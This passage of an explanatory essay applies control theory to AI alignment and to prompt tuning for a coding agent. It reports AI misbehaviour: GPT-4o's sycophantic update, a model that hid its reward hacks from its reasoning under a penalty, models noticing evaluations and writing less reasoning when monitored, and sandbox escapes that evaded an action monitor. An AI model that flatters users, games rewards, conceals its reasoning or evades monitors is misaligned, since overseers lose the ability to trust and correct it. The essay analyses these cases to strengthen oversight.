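*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a general version of this effect. If at least a share α of the data does not respond to the predictor, the multiplier falls to (1 − α)·εβ/γ. A multiplier of 3 would become 0.6 if 80% of the data stayed fixed. Providers could therefore make the loop more stable by keeping a large share of their training data free of scaffold influence.

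This is guidance more than a guarantee. The loss of a large neural network does not have the required curvature. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same predictor twice produces the same data, which is false if editors have revised their scaffolds in between. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes earlier methods that settle on a random mixture of predictors but require many deployments, which would be difficult with language models that providers replace every 6 to 12 months. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) adds that convergence does not show how uncertain the result is.

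The theory addresses oscillation between two systems that adapt to each other, but not whether the state they settle into is good. A behaviour that every scaffold encourages could become the language model's default without anyone having tested it.

### A tuning procedure for the coding agent

None of these guarantees covers behaviour that the evaluation suite never tests, so the rules on database changes and refunds need to be enforced in code, whatever the scores are. For the rest, the editor can combine the methods in the following procedure. Its numbers are a starting point, and because the suite is small, the procedure cannot offer the full guarantee of Sun and colleagues.

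1. **Pin the version.** The company requests a dated version of the language model and saves the prompt in use at the start of each quarter as a reference.

2. **Keep the comparison tasks closed.** The 200 tasks stay the same for 13 weeks. The editor does not read the traces from them and learns only whether each edit passed.

3. **Develop edits on fresh tasks.** Every week the company turns 65 randomly chosen customer jobs into tasks. The editor studies the agent's failures on 50 of them. The other 15 stay unused until the end of the quarter.

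4. **Set a threshold for edits.** The editor compares one edit a week with the current prompt, task by task. Seven wins and one loss pass a 5% test, and so do 15 wins and five losses, but 14 wins and six losses do not. If all 13 edits were useless, this would still let through 0.65 of them on average, or somewhat more if later edits exploited earlier verdicts.

5. **Confirm the total gain once.** By the end of the quarter there are 195 unused tasks. The editor runs the reference prompt and the current prompt on them. If 30 results differ, the current prompt needs at least 20 wins. If it falls short, the editor restores the reference prompt, because 13 weeks of edits may have weakened something untested and there is no good evidence that they helped. This is a strict rule, since a true gain of 3 points would fail it about 70% of the time. The 195 tasks then become the next quarter's comparison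 tasks.

6. **Write the rollback rule in advance.** New prompts go through a staged release, and the betting monitor runs on live jobs that have automatic checks. After an alarm, the editor runs both the reference prompt and the current prompt on the comparison tasks. If only the current prompt has got worse, the editor restores the previous one. If both have, the editor treats it as a model change, discards the old scores and starts a new quarter.

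7. **Decide when to stop.** Suppose the goal is 190 passes, but 14 tasks have failed under every prompt so far. Choosing among those prompts can never give more than 186. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes such a ceiling in a fact-checking system. Of 120 held-out examples, 49 were wrong under the original prompt and all seven alternatives, so even a perfect choice among them for each example would have reached only 59%. The editor should first check whether the 14 tasks have faulty checks, then consider a new tool, a different language model or a lower goal. A long run of rejections is another reason to stop. If each edit had a 20% chance of passing, 13 rejections in a row would happen only about 5% of the time. Stopping means freezing the prompt while the monitor keeps running. After a model change, the editor should try the rejected edits again.

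## Can feedback keep a learned system aligned?

The procedure for the coding agent assumes that the language model stays fixed between releases. A system that keeps learning while people use it also keeps changing, and its goals could change along with its skills. Since 2025, some AI researchers have argued for using feedback control to keep such a system *aligned*, meaning that it continues to behave as its developers and users intend.

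### The case for continual correction

Developers usually align a language model through training before its release. Some researchers argue that this will not be enough for systems that keep learning, especially AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. They compare relying on initial training to aiming a spacecraft carefully at Mars and never correcting its course. Over 225 million km in a straight line, an error of a thousandth of a degree grows to almost 4,000 km, which is more than the radius of Mars. Real missions succeed because engineers measure and correct the deviation along the way.

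Suppose each round of learning moves a system's behaviour by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 rounds without correction, the distance from the target has a standard deviation of 10. If developers remove half of the measured deviation each round, the standard deviation stays below 1.2, however many rounds there are.

Supporters add that a simple controller can steer a complicated plant, as a thermostat does. While the system stays close to its target, its response to small corrections should be roughly proportional, so developers could correct it without a full theory of how it learns. They would still need sensors for every way it might go wrong, corrections that at least push in a known direction, a defined target, and short delays. They could remove most of the delay by pausing learning after each round until testing is finished.

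Critics reply that nobody knows the laws of self-improvement as engineers know those of spaceflight. Abilities may also increase in sudden jumps that small corrections cannot keep up with. And a system might have the wrong goals from the start but cooperate while it is too weak to resist, so its measured deviation would look small until correction no longer worked. Other critics argue that developers have only a vague target and no reliable way to measure how far a system is from it. If developers had such a measure, these critics say, they could train on it and would not need control theory.

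That last claim is too strong, because delay and noise can make a loop unstable even with a good measure. But feedback does depend on accurate measurements. If the sensor in the example always reads 3 too low, the loop will hold the behaviour near 3 instead of 0, with the same small spread.

### Control theory for the whole system

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues more broadly for formal control theory, on the grounds that much alignment research rests on experiments with particular language models, which makes the results hard to generalise, and that few researchers study how different safety methods interact. Perrier divides an AI system into ten layers, from hardware through training and behaviour to regulation. Each layer would have its own measurements and controls, and would provide a guarantee that the next layer could rely on. These guarantees could be probabilistic, since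 control theory can also provide limits that hold with high probability, and even approximate models may give useful safety bounds.

A toy model shows how two layers could fit together. Let w be the list of a language model's weights, u the correction that training applies, and y a measured score, such as toxicity:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t)

y(t) = cᵀ·w(t) + v(t)

Here ξ and v are random noise, and c is a known, fixed list of numbers that converts the weights into the score. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy measurements, estimates w from y, and the controller acts on that estimate. Perrier states that this combination gives the lowest expected cost.

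However, the score y is a single number, however many weights there are. With two weights and c = (1, 1), the score is their sum, so noise makes the weights drift in the direction that leaves the sum unchanged, as in Anderson's example. After 10,000 steps, the standard deviation of the drift is 100 times that of a single step. If each weight has its own noise, Perrier's equation for the filter's long-run uncertainty has no solution, because the uncertainty never stops growing.

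Leakage of 1% per step toward a reference value would limit the spread to about seven times that of a single step. To correct the drift itself, developers would need another measurement that responds differently to the two weights.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Perrier argues that this problem affects every optimisation method, and that control theory has tools for handling worst cases and adversaries.

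Adaptive control requires that a sensor's readings reflect the state that matters and do not depend on whether the plant has information about the measurement. An altimeter meets the second requirement because an aircraft flies at the same height whether the altimeter is on or off. Sensors for language models can fail both requirements.

### An update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a language model in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing before the release. Offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour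 was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

Training for the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

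The A/B test could not reveal this error because it relied partly on the same kind of rating. Suppose users' ratings are the sum of helpfulness and flattery, and the old version scores 5 + 1 = 6 while the new one scores 4 + 3 = 7. Training on ratings would favour the new version even though it is less helpful, and so would an A/B test that uses ratings, however many users take part.

Feedback after the release worked better. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback that took about 24 hours. OpenAI fixed within days a fault that its release tests had missed, which supports the case for continual correction. But sycophancy is fairly easy to see in conversations. A harmful change that users liked could have lasted much longer if nobody had noticed the harm.

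### A penalty that changed the sensor

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google. A penalty for *reward hacking*, earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, was also applied to the language model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The training run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In the first two rows of the table, the starting level is set at 100.

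| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

A developer who counted the terms would have concluded that hacking fell by 61%, when it rose by about a quarter. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

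In Perrier's equation, the penalty changed c, which the toy model treats as fixed. The number of hacking-related terms for each sign of hacking fell to 39/126, or 31%, of its starting value. A filter that still used the old value would have estimated hacking at less than a third of its true level.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the process that set the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it less likely that they would have declined anyway with more training. Two runs are not many, but the penalty could plausibly have caused the decline without the model intending to hide anything, because training reinforces whatever lowers the penalty, and leaving out certain words lowers it. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

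The coding agent's editor could make the same mistake without any training. Suppose the editor counts the final reports in which the agent says it skipped tests, and keeps edits that lower the count. It would then keep an edit that makes the reports vaguer. The editor should instead check the log of commands, which shows whether the tests ran.

### Models that consider whether they are being tested

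The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests language models before their release, defines *monitorability* in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The nearest idea in control theory is *observability*, which means that measurements are enough to determine the plant's state. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties behind monitorability are weakening. Some are weakening faster than expected, according to the accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026).

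凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three findings about how language models respond to being observed. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. The OpenAI result is the most direct evidence that a sensor's reading can depend on what the language model has been told about the sensor.

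The 96% figure matters only if suspicion is more common in tests than in real use and also changes the model's behaviour. The figure alone does not show such a change. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the measured rate is about 0.3%. If it suspects one in only 20% of real tasks, the true rate there is about 4%, and adding more test runs would not reveal the difference. If it were just as suspicious in real use as in tests, the true rate would also be about 0.3%.

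Written reasoning may also reveal less because models need it less. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

AISI also tested a monitor that saw only a model's actions while the model tried to leave a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what it can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful, especially for behaviour that is hard to hide or takes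 long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Why this is not an ordinary disturbance

In the standard model of measurement, a sensor reads

y = x + n

where x is the true state and n is noise. The noise may be large, but it does not depend on the controller's design. An engineer can therefore study the noise, design a controller for it, and expect the same kind of noise when the controller is running. But if a language model responds to information about how developers test and correct it, n depends on their method. A new test can then bring a new error with it.

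Unmodeled dynamics also respond to the controller, but they follow a fixed law. An engineer could have measured the extra lag in Rohrs's plant because testing for it would not have changed it. A plant that anticipates its controller can behave differently when it is being tested.

Worst-case methods, which Perrier recommends, avoid part of this problem. They assume only that the disturbance n stays within a limit, and they cover every disturbance within that limit, including deliberate opposition. But something outside the language model has to enforce the limit, such as the fixed catalog of actions that one of the 2026 stability certificates relies on. Without such a limit, these methods guarantee nothing, and a measured misbehaviour rate of 0.3% is compatible with almost any rate in real use.

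Perrier also proposes using game theory, which treats two interacting AI systems as players who each choose the best strategy against the other. Game theory fits a plant that anticipates its controller much better than the noise model does. However, Perrier's equations require each player's objective, and a language model's objective is what the developers are trying to find out.

### Slow change and separate measurements

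Slow change still helps, because it limits how far a system can move between measurements and makes causes easier to find. OpenAI tested many of its adjustments separately and then released them in one update. Smaller releases might have shown which combination made the model sycophantic. But slow change does not seem to protect a behaviour that nobody measures. The self-revising agents, for example, refused fewer harmful requests after gradually collecting coding strategies.

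Combining measurements helps most when their errors have different causes. Two monitors that each miss 20% of problems will both miss only 4% if their errors are unrelated, but the second adds nothing if they miss the same problems. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists four kinds of check at OpenAI: fixed tests, monitoring during training, monitoring of internal use, and automated auditors that look for misbehaviour. Internal use is real work, so a large gap between its results and those of the fixed tests would be a warning. Results from the monitor on the coding agent's live jobs can be compared with fixed tests in the same way.

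At least one measurement should also stay out of training. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate updates have a hidden flaw, and a monitor detects 80 of them. If developers discard those 80, 20 of the remaining 920 updates are flawed, or 2.2%. Suppose they instead retrain the 80 until the monitor no longer flags them, and the retraining fixes half but only hides the flaw in the other half. Then 60 of the 1,000 updates are flawed, or 6%, and the monitor detects none of them. Google's comparison run supports this reasoning, since the mentions of hacking stayed informative when the penalty could not affect them.

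Developers also need tests of properties that nobody is trying to improve, and somebody has to think of these properties first. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but that nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for it existed yet. People who use a system freely may notice such things before anyone has written a test, as OpenAI's expert testers partly did. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.
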